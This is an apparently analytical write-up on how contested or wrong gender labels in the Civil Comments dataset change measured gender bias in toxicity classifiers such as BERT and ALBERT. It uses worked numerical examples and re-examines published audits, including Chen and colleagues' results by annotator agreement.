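This figure allows a rough estimate of what the margin rule removes. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts 48,870 comments that mention men and 58,584 that mention women. If 40% of the comments about men also mention women, about 19,500 comments are in both groups, and about 87,900 separate comments are in at least one. Chen and colleagues kept 58,602: 42,523 for training, 10,631 for validation and 5,448 for testing. They dropped about a third of the comments that an at-least-half rule would have kept, and about two-thirds of those dropped were joint mentions. These estimates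 assume that the benchmark's counts follow the at-least-half rule and that the 40% overlap holds outside the test data. Some joint mentions also have contested labels, such as five votes out of ten for each gender.

The rule doesn't remove every comment that mentions both genders. A comment with a female share of 1.0 and a male share of 0.4 stays in the women's group, although four in ten annotators thought it also mentioned a man. This may be why Chen and colleagues still had trouble with comments that mention both genders when they swapped gender words.

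There is good reason to leave comments that mention both women and men out of a comparison between the two, because counting them in both groups can shrink the measured gap. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 comments that mention only women and 10 of 100 that mention only men, a gap of 10 percentage points. It also flags 10 of 50 comments that mention both. If these 50 count in both groups, the rates become 30 out of 150 and 20 out of 150. The gap falls to 6.7 points because the two groups now share a third of their comments, even though the classifier is no fairer.

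An auditor can remove joint mentions more directly by dropping only the comments whose female and male shares are both at least 0.5. This rule is easier to interpret than the margin rule because it removes comments for only one reason.

### The same share from four or ten annotators

All these rules use shares and ignore the number of annotators, which matters because a small panel can produce only a few different shares. *WILDS* reports at least ten crowdworkers per comment, but some comments had fewer.

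| Annotators | Possible shares | Votes for at least 0.5 | Votes for more than 0.5 | Votes for at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 0, 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 0.86, 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A threshold of 0.9 allows one dissenter among ten annotators but none among four or seven. Ties are possible only with an even number of annotators, so "at least half" and "more than half" give the same result for a comment with seven annotators.

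For the most contested comments, that choice matters a lot. Suppose exactly half of all possible annotators would tick "female" for a comment, and Jigsaw picks some of them at random. With four annotators, the comment has a 69% chance of scoring at least 0.5 but only a 31% chance of scoring above it. With ten, the chances are 62% and 38%, and with seven both are 50%. Whether the comment enters the women's group is then largely luck, and the odds depend on the panel size and how the auditor treats ties.

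Unanimous labels also vary in strength. Let *p* be the share of all possible annotators who would tick "female", and suppose that before the vote every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If *k* of *n* annotators then tick it, the updated probabilities for *p* follow a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. For a unanimous vote, the probability that *p* is above some value *x* is

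$$P(p > x) = 1 - x^{\,n+1}$$

For a comment with four votes out of four, the average estimate of *p* is 0.83, and the probability that more than 90% of all annotators would agree is 41%. For a comment with ten out of ten, the estimate is 0.92 and the probability is 69%. Both comments have a label of 1.0, so an auditor who keeps only comments with full agreement treats them as equally certain.

The same calculation works for split votes. If one of four annotators ticks "female", the probability that most annotators would do so is 19%, so if the higher-share rule put the comment in the women's group, it would usually be wrong by that standard. The probability is 81% for three votes out of four and 73% for six out of ten.

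These percentages depend on the starting assumption. If nearly all annotators agree about most comments, *p* is usually close to 0 or 1, and four votes out of four are stronger evidence than the calculation suggests. The calculation also doesn't account for mistakes that most annotators would make.

### What published audits chose

Baldini and colleagues merged gender with sexual orientation, so their "gender" group includes comments about women, men, transgender people, gay people and several others. Their reasons were that the labels describe what a comment mentions rather than who wrote it, that most of the narrower groups contain far less than 1% of the data, and that the narrower groups overlap.

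They write that a comment belongs to the merged group if any of the narrower annotations exists, which could mean that a single vote is enough. The group's size suggests a stricter rule, because the group would probably be much larger if one vote were enough. It has 88,572 comments in the competition's training file. Borkan and colleagues' counts, with the same 40% overlap, imply about 80,000 comments about women or men, and comments about sexual orientation would add several thousand more.

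Bui and von der Wense (2024) used the same merged group, also with 88,572 comments, in *The Trade-off between Performance, Efficiency, and Fairness in Adapter Modules*, a study of a more efficient way to train classifiers. But they used a different rule for HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. They followed the majority of annotators on whether a post was toxic, but counted an identity if even one annotator had mentioned it. They don't explain why they required only one annotator for identity.

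HateXplain is a rare case that shows how much such choices can change a group's size. Two teams used the same posts, divided in the same way. Baldini and colleagues had 3,873 posts in their gender group, and Bui and von der Wense had 4,179, or 8% more. The extra 306 must therefore come from how the researchers assigned identities.

Other researchers keep women and men separate. In *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether privacy-protecting training makes toxicity classifiers less fair. They compared comments about men, women and transgender people with background comments. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, they counted a label if at least 50% of annotators had chosen it, but they give no such threshold for the identity labels in Civil Comments.

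Their Civil Comments test set has 2,112 comments about men, 2,602 about women and 129 about transgender people. Only 26 of the 129 are toxic, so if the classifier's prediction changes for one of them, that group's true positive rate moves by almost 4 percentage points.

These counts also help explain why published group sizes differ. The 2023 benchmark has 4,386 more comments about men and 5,155 more about women than Borkan and colleagues reported. Two test sets like Islam and colleagues' would add 4,224 comments about men and 5,204 about women. The competition had two test sets of equal size, so the benchmark probably includes them and Borkan and colleagues' counts don't. Group sizes can therefore differ even when researchers use the same rules.

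Merging comments about women and comments about men makes a larger group and avoids having to decide where comments that mention both belong, but the merged group can't be used to measure a difference between women and men. If a classifier is too harsh on comments about women and too lenient by the same amount on comments about men, the two errors can cancel out.

Baldini and colleagues did measure fairness for the narrower groups, using equalized odds. This is the larger of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between a group's comments and all other comments. For BERT, it was 0.12 for comments about women and 0.13 for comments about men, and they took this similarity as support for using the merged group. However, equalized odds doesn't show the direction of the gap, so the classifier could have been too harsh on one gender and too lenient on the other.

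The merged score also hid a problem with comments about LGBT people. When Baldini and colleagues adjusted BERT's scores to make them fairer, the figure for the merged group fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and the figures for women and men both fell to 0.07. The figure for LGBT people stayed at 0.15.

### Comparing a group with the whole dataset

Most comments in Civil Comments have no identity labels, so an auditor who compares women's comments with "all other comments" is partly comparing them with unlabelled comments about women. Baldini and colleagues argue that equalized odds is still valid, because an auditor can compare the group with the whole dataset instead. For toxic comments, the gap is then

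$$\left|P(\text{predicted toxic} \mid \text{toxic, in the group}) - P(\text{predicted toxic} \mid \text{toxic})\right|$$

Estimating the group's rate well requires only enough labelled comments. The rate for the whole dataset doesn't use identity labels, so missing ones can't affect it.

Suppose 12% of toxic comments mention women, and a classifier catches 80% of these and 70% of the rest. With complete labels, the gap between the two groups is 10 points. If only a quarter of the comments about women are labelled as such, the others are counted with the rest of the dataset. This raises the rate for the rest to 70.9% and shrinks the gap to 9.1 points. The rate for the whole dataset is 71.2% in both cases, so the gap between comments labelled as mentioning women and the whole dataset stays at 8.8 points.

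This gap is smaller than 10 points because the whole dataset includes the group itself. If *s* is the group's share of the toxic comments, the relationship is

$$\text{gap with whole dataset} = (1 - s) \times \text{gap with all other comments}$$

Both gaps are zero in the same cases, and they are nearly equal for small groups. This helps Baldini and colleagues, because their main text defines equalized odds as a comparison with all other comments, but their argument about missing labels uses the whole dataset. In the example, the comparison they define would be wrong by less than a point.

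The argument holds for labels that are missing at random. If Jigsaw's preselection favoured obvious mentions of women, the labelled comments aren't typical of the group, and more of them wouldn't correct the estimate. The argument doesn't cover labels that annotators got wrong, because those errors still change which comments are in the group.

*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) tests a method for correcting underreporting on both Civil Comments and hospital records. For Civil Comments, it uses a different reference group, comments that mention no gender. It draws these only from the 448,000 comments with identity labels, so unlabeled comments aren't counted as mentioning no gender. But the labels determine both the gender groups and the reference group, so a comment that mentions a woman could end up in the reference group if annotators missed the mention.

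A direct comparison between women and men needs no reference group and excludes comments without identity labels. The result still depends on whether the labelled comments are typical and on which gender the assignment rule gives to comments whose gender label annotators disagreed on.

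## How do wrong gender labels change a bias score?

If annotators label a comment about a man as female, the classifier's prediction for it counts towards the rate for women instead of the rate for men. How much this changes the gap between the two rates depends on how many mislabeled comments each group contains, and on whether the classifier treats them like other comments about the same gender.

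### Errors unrelated to the classifier's predictions

In the simplest case, every comment is about either women or men and never both. Say the classifier flags 10% of the comments about women and 13% of those about men, so the true gap is −3 percentage points. Because of labelling mistakes, 10% of the comments in the women's group are really about men, and 15% of those in the men's group are really about women. Call these shares *a* and *b*. (Here *b* is a share of wrong labels, not a base rate.)

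Assume also that the error is non-differential. The classifier then flags comments about men 13% of the time whichever label they have, and comments about women 10% of the time. The women's group is a mixture of the two:

$$0.90 \times 10\% + 0.10 \times 13\% = 10.3\%$$

So is the men's group:

$$0.85 \times 13\% + 0.15 \times 10\% = 12.55\%$$

The measured gap is 10.3 − 12.55 = −2.25 points, three-quarters of the true one.

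To get the general result, write *w* for the true rate for women and *m* for the true rate for men. The measured gap is

$$[(1-a)w + am] - [(1-b)m + bw]$$

Collecting the terms in *w* and *m* gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - a - b)(w - m)$$

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15, the measured gap is 0.75 times the true gap. Errors of this kind can't create a gap where none exists, and they reverse a gap only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, both groups contain the same mixture of comments and the measured gap is zero.

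*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a paper on errors in AI-generated labels, credits the result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved it for two common fairness measures, which correspond here to the positive prediction rate gap and the true positive rate gap for toxic comments.

For the true positive rate gap, *a* and *b* must be the shares of wrong labels among toxic comments only. These can differ from the overall shares even if annotators label toxic and non-toxic comments equally carefully. For example, suppose the women's group has 1,000 comments, 100 of which are really about men, and that 10% of comments about women and 12% of comments about men are toxic. The group then contains 90 toxic comments about women and 12 about men, so *a* is 10% overall but 11.8% among the toxic comments.

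Base rates are also averages, so the same label errors shrink the gap that a perfect classifier would have. If the true base rates differ by 2.8 points, labels with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15 reduce the measured difference to 2.1. When an auditor compares a classifier's gap with the perfect classifier's, both gaps have shrunk by a quarter.

The formula is exact only on average. If 100 comments about men end up in a women's group of 1,000, the classifier should flag about 13 of them, but by chance it could easily flag 7 or 20. Either result would move the women's rate by 0.6 or 0.7 points, about as much as the gap shrank in the first example (0.75 points).

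### Errors related to the predictions

Labelling errors can make a difference look larger as well as smaller. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call researchers' common assumption that errors can only shrink a difference a widespread misconception. Random errors do only shrink it in a simple comparison, but systematic errors can bias a result in any direction, and even random ones can exaggerate an effect in a regression with several explanatory variables. The formula above therefore doesn't carry over to an audit that also controls for, say, the length of each comment.

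Errors in gender labels could be related to the classifier's predictions when a comment contains a gendered insult. For example, someone might insult a bank with a vulgar word for the female genitals. The comment mentions no woman, but the word might lead some annotators to tick "female" and the classifier to flag the comment as toxic.

The table keeps the true rates at 10% for women and 13% for men. It adds comments like these to one group at a time, where they make up 10% of the comments. They mention neither women nor men, so the true gap stays at −3 points.

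| Group with the wrong labels | How often the classifier flags the mislabelled comments | Women's group | Men's group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 10% | 13% | −3 |
| women's | 30% | 12% | 13% | −1 |
| women's | 50% | 14% | 13% | +1 |
| men's | 30% | 10% | 14.7% | −4.7 |

The same amount of label error can shrink, reverse or widen the measured gap, so an auditor who knows only that 10% of one group's labels are wrong cannot tell which has happened.

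When annotators put comments about one group in the other, the error can change both groups' rates. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of 900 comments about women and 13% of 1,100 comments about men, so the true gap (women's rate minus men's) is −3 points. Annotators label 100 of the comments about men as female, and the classifier flags 30 of these. The women's group now has 1,000 comments and a rate of 12%. The men's group has lost 30 of its 143 flagged comments, so its rate falls to 11.3%, and the measured gap is +0.7 points. If the classifier had flagged the 100 mislabelled comments at the usual 13%, the measured gap would have been −2.7 points.

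Farahat derives an exact formula for such cases. It starts with the shrunken gap, here −2.7 points, and adds one term for each gender. The term for men is the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags mislabeled and correctly labeled comments about men, multiplied by a weight. In the example, the classifier flags 30% of the mislabeled comments and 11.3% of the correctly labeled ones. Multiplying this 18.7-point difference by the weight of 0.18 adds 3.4 points, which changes the gap from −2.7 to +0.7. The term for women is zero because no comments about women are mislabeled.

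Farahat found this kind of error in a set of 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, mostly those with long advertisements that mentioned remote work only once. Long advertisements tend to be for better-paid jobs, so the errors made the pay gap between remote and other jobs look nearly 40% too small. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared, which suggests that which jobs the model missed mattered more than how many.

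Annotators can also miss a mention of gender in a long comment. If a toxicity classifier flags long comments at a different rate than short ones, that error is differential too. Nobody seems to have measured this for the gender labels in Civil Comments.

Wrong labels can severely distort a bias score when the label depends on the same thing as the decision. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an invented example in which a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants of race A and 30 of race B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race guesses it from the neighbourhood and gets 30% of each group wrong. If these errors were non-differential (unrelated to approval within each race),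 the measured gap would shrink to 16 points. But the auditor labels every approved applicant A and every rejected applicant B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

Gender labels from a language model could have a milder version of this problem, because the model labels the same text that the toxicity classifier scores. If the same insult affects both the label and the score, the labels partly sort comments by their toxicity score.

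*Who Gets Counted?* compares the self-reported race of 19,998 North Carolina voters with the race that several tools inferred from their names and, in some cases, addresses. The true gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration was 52.9 points, but it was 36% to 65% smaller when each tool's best guess was used as the voter's race. The true difference in average age was 4.3 years, which a surname-only tool underestimated at 1.2 years and Claude Haiku 4.5 overestimated at 10.3 years. Most of Haiku's error came from voters it had left unlabelled, but wrong labels added about 1.6 years.

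### Errors that are more common in toxic comments

An error in gender labels can distort one bias measure and leave another unchanged. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic comments and 5% of non-toxic ones, whether they are about women or men. The dataset has 900 comments about women and 1,100 about men, and 10% of each group are toxic, so all the true gaps between genders are zero.

Annotators then label 100 comments about men as female. If 10 of these are toxic, matching the base rate, all the gaps stay at zero. The table shows what happens if 50 are toxic, perhaps because insults confused the annotators.

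| | Women's group | Men's group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 140 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | +8 points |
| Comments flagged | 155 of 1,000 | 95 of 1,000 | +6 points |
| Toxic comments flagged | 112 of 140 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 0 |
| Non-toxic comments flagged | 43 of 860 (5%) | 47 of 940 (5%) | 0 |

The positive prediction rate gap has gone from 0 to +6 points without any unfairness in the classifier. The true positive rate gaps are still zero because each compares comments within one class, which gives auditors another reason to report them. Wrong gender labels leave these gaps at zero only if the classifier treats mislabelled comments like others of the same gender and class, and errors in the toxicity labels would make this less reliable.

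### Why small groups suffer most

The shares *a* and *b* describe the groups an auditor compares, and they can be very different from the annotators' error rates. Suppose a test set has 10,000 comments, and 1,000 of them mention women. Annotators miss 180 of these and wrongly mark 180 of the other 9,000 as "female". Their error rate is 18% on comments that mention women and 2% on comments that don't. By these rates, the missed mentions look like the bigger problem.

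False mentions affect the gap between the women's group and the background more than missed mentions do. The 180 false mentions make up 18% of a women's group of 1,000, while the 180 missed ones make up 2% of a background of 9,000. If the errors are non-differential, the gap shrinks by 20%, and false mentions cause nine-tenths of that loss.

Wrong gender labels affect the bias score more for rarer groups. Civil Comments has about 450,000 comments with identity labels, and Borkan and colleagues count 53,429 that mention women and 2,499 that mention transgender people. If annotators wrongly ticked "female" on one in every thousand comments that mention no women, about 400 comments in the women's group would be wrong, or 0.7% of the group. The same error rate for "transgender" would produce about 450 wrong comments, or 18% of that group.

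A test on parliamentary speeches shows the effect of group size in real data. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used a language model to judge whether House of Commons speeches supported women's political rights. Its gender labels describe the speaker, not the people mentioned. Of the relevant speeches, 389 were by women and 2,303 by men. The model judged 92.8% of the women's speeches and 70.1% of the men's to be supportive, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

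To check whether mislabelled speakers could explain the gap, Khursheed and colleagues flipped the gender labels of 80 randomly chosen speeches, or 3% of the total, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 1,000 times. The gap was statistically significant every time, but it averaged 19.1 points, 16% smaller than with the original labels.

With two groups of equal size, flipping 3% of the labels would make *a* and *b* both 3%, and the gap would shrink by 6%. But most of the speeches were by men, so most of the flips moved a man's speech into the women's group. On average, about 68 of the 80 flips did this and 12 did the reverse. The women's group then had about 446 speeches, of which 15.3% were really by men, while only 0.5% of the speeches in the men's group were really by women. The formula gives

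$$(1 - 0.153 - 0.005) \times 22.7 = 19.1$$

which matches the result of the test.

Real errors in these labels are probably differential, unlike random flips, which are non-differential by design. Women could not stand for Parliament before 1918, so Khursheed and colleagues labelled all earlier MPs as male, and any real mistakes must involve later MPs. Men's support rose from 54% in the last decades of the nineteenth century to 91% after 1950. If all 68 men's speeches mislabelled as women's dated from after 1950, the gap would be about 22.9 points, almost the same as with no errors. The random test may therefore overstate how much real mistakes would change the gap.

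Missed mentions can still distort the measured gap substantially if they are related to the classifier's predictions. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments about women and 9,000 others, suppose the classifier flags 10% of the former and 7% of the latter, a gap of +3 points. Annotators make no false mentions but miss 180 comments about women, and the classifier flags 25% of those. The flag rate falls to 6.7% for the 820 comments left in the women's group and rises to 7.4% for the background, so the measured gap is −0.6 points. An auditor who reread the women's group would find no mistakes, because every comment left in it is about women.

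### AUC measures

An AUC is also an average, taken over pairs of comments. The BPSN AUC pairs toxic background comments with non-toxic comments about women. If some of the non-toxic comments labelled "female" are really background comments, the measured AUC mixes the intended pairs with pairs in which both comments are background.

Say the true BPSN AUC is 0.85, and the classifier does better within the background, where the AUC is 0.97. If 10% of the non-toxic comments in the women's group really belong to the background, and the classifier scores them like other non-toxic background comments, the measured value is

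$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.97 = 0.862$$

The classifier looks slightly fairer than it is. The change of 0.012 is small, but it is larger than the differences Al Hakim and colleagues found between full-precision and compressed language models, which were at most 0.007.

Subgroup AUC takes both comments in each pair from the women's group, so either one can be wrong. If 10% of the toxic and 10% of the non-toxic comments are really background, only 81% of the pairs are correct. Another 18% have one wrong comment and 1% have two. Let the true Subgroup AUC be 0.88 and the true BNSP AUC 0.98, with the other values as before. The measured Subgroup AUC is then

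$$0.81 \times 0.88 + 0.09 \times 0.85 + 0.09 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.97 = 0.887$$

Labeling errors that are related to the classifier's scores can push an AUC the other way. For example, the wrongly included comments might contain a gendered word that the classifier scores too highly, so that toxic background comments score higher than them only 60% of the time. The BPSN AUC is then 0.825, and the classifier looks less fair to women than it is.

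Wrong gender labels can change the score only by a limited amount. If 10% of the non-toxic comments are mislabeled, 90% of the pairs are still correct and contribute 0.765 to the BPSN AUC. The other pairs can add between 0 and 0.10, so the measured value is between 0.765 and 0.865. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a more general limit. If a classifier meets their AUC fairness target with unreliable group labels, it can miss the target for the true groups by at most the total variation distance between the pairs formed with the unreliable labels and those formed with the true ones. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. In the example, it is at most 0.10.

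Wu and colleagues also show that when developers use wrong labels to make a classifier fairer, the labels change the classifier as well as its measured bias. They trained models with an existing method for reducing AUC gaps and flipped up to half the group labels in the training data. The more labels they flipped, the larger the models' AUC gaps were on the test data.

### The causal gap

Wrong labels affect the causal gap differently because this measure compares each comment with a gender-swapped version of itself. A comment contributes +1 if the classifier flags only the female version, −1 if it flags only the male version, and 0 if it flags both or neither.

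A comment without gender words contributes nothing to the bias score, because the swap leaves it unchanged. The list of words to swap determines which words count as gender words. Chen and colleagues swapped only pronouns and the titles "mr", "ms" and "mrs" in a set of online biographies. With that list, the comment about a missing little girl would contribute zero even if its label were correct. Chen and colleagues used a software package called gender-bender to swap words in Civil Comments.

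A wrong label can reverse the sign of a comment's contribution to the bias score. Suppose a classifier flags a comment about a woman but wouldn't flag the same comment about a man. The correct contribution is +1. If annotators labelled the comment male, an auditor who relies on the label treats the original as the male version and the gender-swapped text as the female one. The contribution becomes −1, which changes the total by 2.

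If the errors are unrelated to the size of the effect, the result is another simple formula. Let *z* be the share of comments without gender words, *e* the share with gender words but the wrong label, and *c* the average effect of the swap in comments with gender words. Then

$$\text{measured causal gap} = (1 - z - 2e)\,c$$

If the effect is +2 points, 10% of comments lack gender words, and 5% have the wrong label, the measured gap is +1.6 points. The 5% with wrong labels lower the gap by 0.2 points, as much as the 10% that contribute nothing.

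A wrong label can't reverse the sign if the auditor makes every gender word female in one version of the comment and male in the other, since this doesn't use the label. It also can't reverse the sign if the auditor takes the absolute value of each comment's contribution. Chen and colleagues define the gap for a single comment with an absolute value, but drop it to see which gender the model is biased against.

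False mentions can also affect the causal gap for reasons unrelated to a person's gender. If a comment about a straw man argument is in the men's group, a program that swaps "man" for "woman" produces "straw woman". The classifier may score the comment differently because the new phrase is odd, and that difference counts towards the causal gap.

### Comments that don't fit the formula

The factor (1 − *a* − *b*) is based on each comment being about either women or men. Many comments mention both, and some of them stay in the data even if the auditor's assignment rule is meant to drop them.

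The classifier may flag comments about both genders more often, or less often, than comments about either gender alone. Suppose it flags 20% of them, compared with 10% of comments about women only and 13% of those about men only. If comments about both genders make up 10% of the women's group, that group's rate rises to 11% and the gap shrinks from −3 to −2 points. If they make up 10% of the men's group instead, that group's rate rises to 13.7% and the gap grows to −3.7 points. The formula gives only values between −3 and zero unless most of the labels are wrong.

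Comments that mention no gender cause the same problem when annotators mislabel them, even if they do so at random. If 10% of the women's group are background comments, which the classifier flags 7% of the time, the women's rate falls to 9.7% and the gap grows from −3 to −3.3 points, although the error is non-differential. The formula still works for comparing the women's group with the background, because the mislabeled comments then come from the other group in the comparison.

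Ambiguous comments, such as the "Give a man a fish" proverb, have no true gender label. An auditor can't say what share of their labels is wrong, so *a* and *b* have no definite value.

Whether an auditor counts generic uses of "man" as mentions of men can still change the measured gap. For example, a classifier might flag 13% of 900 comments that clearly mention men and 4% of 100 comments that use "man" to mean anyone. The men's rate is then 12.1% if the auditor includes the generic comments and 13% if not. If the women's rate is 10%, the gap (women minus men) is −2.1 or −3 points.

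## Is measured bias larger or smaller where gender labels are contested?

Only one study seems to have tested this directly. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues grouped comments by how many annotators agreed on the gender and measured each classifier's bias in each group. The statistical gap between comments about women and about men was probably smallest where all the annotators agreed. It was largest where about one annotator in ten dissented, rather than among the most contested comments. The causal gap, which measures the effect of swapping gender words, was similar in every group. However, the test set was so small that chance could have produced this pattern.

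### The classifiers and how they were trained

The study mainly compares ways to make classifiers less biased. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on 42,523 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested them on another 5,448. Because training is partly random, they trained each classifier five times and averaged the results.

Besides ordinary training, they tried several methods that change the training data. Oversampling adds examples from underrepresented groups, and undersampling removes examples from overrepresented ones. Reweighting keeps every comment but changes how much each one counts. The training data has 2,504 toxic comments that mention women and 2,123 that mention men. If toxicity were unrelated to gender, there would be about 2,717 and 1,910. Under the standard formula, each toxic comment about women therefore counts as 1.09 comments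 and each one about men as 0.90.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training comment with the gender words swapped. For example, "she is an idiot" is copied as "he is an idiot", with the same toxicity label. The classifier then has little basis for associating either gender with toxicity. Chen and colleagues also combined augmentation with each of the other methods, and applied it to Zari, a version of ALBERT initially trained on gender-swapped text.

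The table shows the gaps in how often each classifier predicted "toxic", in percentage points. A negative number means a lower rate for women.

| Training method | BERT, statistical | BERT, causal | ALBERT, statistical | ALBERT, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 | −2.73 | +0.42 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | +1.33 | −1.79 | +0.81 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | +1.67 | −2.37 | +1.00 |
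| Reweighting | −1.44 | +1.44 | −1.70 | +0.95 |
| Augmentation | −3.02 | +0.25 | −3.14 | +0.20 |
| Augmentation, using Zari | | | −2.89 | −0.05 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | −2.09 | +0.18 | −2.29 | +0.01 |
| Undersampling and augmentation | −1.90 | +0.11 | −2.22 | +0.08 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | −1.76 | +0.33 | −1.96 | +0.24 |

With ordinary training, ALBERT's two gaps, like BERT's, had opposite signs. Methods meant to reduce one gap tended to widen the other. Augmentation cut BERT's causal gap from +0.89 to +0.25, but its statistical gap grew slightly. Oversampling more than halved the statistical gap but made the causal gap about 50% larger. Perhaps the classifier learned to flag more comments about women partly by treating female words as a sign of toxicity. The combined methods reduced both gaps.

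A second experiment helps explain why the two gaps can differ. Chen and colleagues trained a simple model to predict people's occupations from online biographies. The model gives each word a weight, and they set the weights of all the gendered words on their list to zero. Swapping "he" for "she" then had no effect on the model's predictions, so the causal gap was zero for all 28 occupations. But the model still predicted most occupations more reliably for one gender than the other, because women's and men's biographies also differ in their remaining words. Comments about women and men probably differ in topic and wording too, which can change the statistical gap but not the causal one.

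### Results at each level of agreement

In the appendix, Chen and colleagues divided the test comments into four ranges by agreement level, the share of annotators who chose the comment's assigned gender. The table shows the votes in each range and what the researchers reported about the statistical gap.

| Agreement level | Votes out of 4 | Votes out of 10 | Statistical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | none | 6 or 7 | in between |
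| 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 | 8 | in between |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | none | 9 | "highest" |
| 0.95 or above | 4 | 10 | "lowest" |

They report that the same ranges are highest and lowest for every training method and both models, while the causal gaps "remain similar" across the ranges. The text gives the third range as 0.85 to 0.96, which overlaps with the fourth, but the chart ends it at 0.95. The overlap hardly matters, because a share between 0.95 and 0.96 requires at least 20 annotators.

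A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues don't say what they mean by the "highest" gap. The overall gaps are negative, so it could be the one closest to zero, such as −1, or the one furthest from zero, such as −5.

Their chart suggests that by "highest" they mean largest in size, which here is the most negative gap. Its vertical axis for the statistical gap covers 0 to −6 for BERT and 0 to −8 for ALBERT. In the text embedded in the PDF, the axis labels run 0, −2, −4, −6, whereas those on the appendix's other vertical axes run from lowest to highest. Chen and colleagues therefore probably drew this axis upside down, so that larger negative gaps appear as taller bars.

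ALBERT's overall gaps support this interpretation. An axis that extends to −8 suggests that at least one ALBERT classifier had a gap beyond −6 in some range. If "lowest" meant most negative, this gap would have to be in the top range, which probably contains about half the comments. That range alone would produce an overall gap of about −3 points. ALBERT's largest overall gap was −3.14, so the other three ranges would have almost no gap. A gap beyond −6 fits the overall figures better if it comes from the 0.85 to 0.95 range, which probably contains far fewer comments. This isn't conclusive, because the paper doesn't print the gap or the number of comments for each range.

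Even if "highest" means largest in size, the result doesn't show that bias grows as labels become more contested, because the gap was larger with one dissenter in ten than with three or four. Chen and colleagues had also dropped every comment whose female and male shares differed by 0.5 or less, so the test leaves out the most contested comments.

The top two ranges may not differ much in how contested their comments are. The earlier calculation for small panels gives the same estimate for four votes out of four as for nine out of ten, which is that about 83% of all possible annotators would agree. If most comments in the top range had only four annotators, the difference between the largest and smallest gaps would have little to do with disagreement.

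### Could wrong labels explain the pattern?

If wrong labels are unrelated to the classifier's predictions, they shrink the statistical gap, so the gap should be smallest where the labels are least reliable (below 0.75) and largest where annotators are unanimous. Chen and colleagues probably found the opposite, with the smallest gap where annotators were unanimous.

The explanation also doesn't fit if "highest" means closest to zero. In that case, the gap was closest to zero between 0.85 and 0.95 and most negative at 0.95 or above. The unanimous comments fit the explanation, but the comments below 0.75 should have had a gap even closer to zero than those between 0.85 and 0.95.

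Labelling errors can widen a gap if they are related to the classifier's predictions. However, few labels should be wrong when nine annotators out of ten agree, so the classifier would have to flag the mislabelled comments far more often than the rest to widen the gap much. Suppose it flags 13% of the correctly labelled comments about men, and 5% of the men's group is mislabelled. To raise the group's rate to 16%, which widens the gap by 3 points, it would have to flag 73% of the mislabelled comments. This could happen if nearly all of them contained insults, but it seems unlikely.

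The labels could be inaccurate even though the causal gaps are similar. If 10% of labels were wrong and each error reversed its comment's contribution to the gap, BERT's causal gap of +0.89 would fall only to +0.71. The five training runs varied by about 0.10 around their average, so a drop of this size would be hard to notice in a chart.

### Could base rates explain it?

Part of the overall statistical gap comes from the difference in base rates, which are 10.0% for women and 12.1% for men. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about −2.1 points.

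The paper's counts are a better basis for recalculating these base rates than its percentages, one of which is misprinted. The paper lists non-toxic comments about men as 26.29% of the training data, but their count of 15,431 is 36.29%. Using the misprinted figure would make the base rate for men appear to be 16%.

The published results make it possible to estimate how much of BERT's gap comes from base rates. Let *b* again be the base rate, *t* the share of toxic comments caught and *f* the share of non-toxic comments wrongly flagged, with Δ for the women's value minus the men's and a bar for the average of the two. Then

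$$\text{statistical gap} = \Delta b\,(\bar t - \bar f) + \bar b\,\Delta t + (1-\bar b)\,\Delta f$$

BERT caught toxic comments about women 2.77 points less often than those about men. It also wrongly flagged non-toxic comments about women 1.28 points less often, so Δ*f* is −1.28. With an average base rate of 11.1%, the last two terms are −0.31 and −1.14 points. The difference in base rates accounts for the remaining points, about −1.3, which is nearly half of the −2.79-point gap. Most of the rest comes from BERT wrongly flagging non-toxic comments about men more often than those about women.

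The statistical gap will be larger in any agreement range where the base rates of women and men differ more. The calculation implies that each additional point of difference in base rates adds about 0.65 points to BERT's gap. The table shows two invented ranges in which BERT's errors differ between women and men by the same amounts as in the full test set.

| | Toxic, women | Toxic, men | BERT's statistical gap |
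|---|---|---|---|
| One dissenter in ten | 9.0% | 14.5% | about −5.0 |
| Unanimous | 10.5% | 11.3% | about −2.0 |

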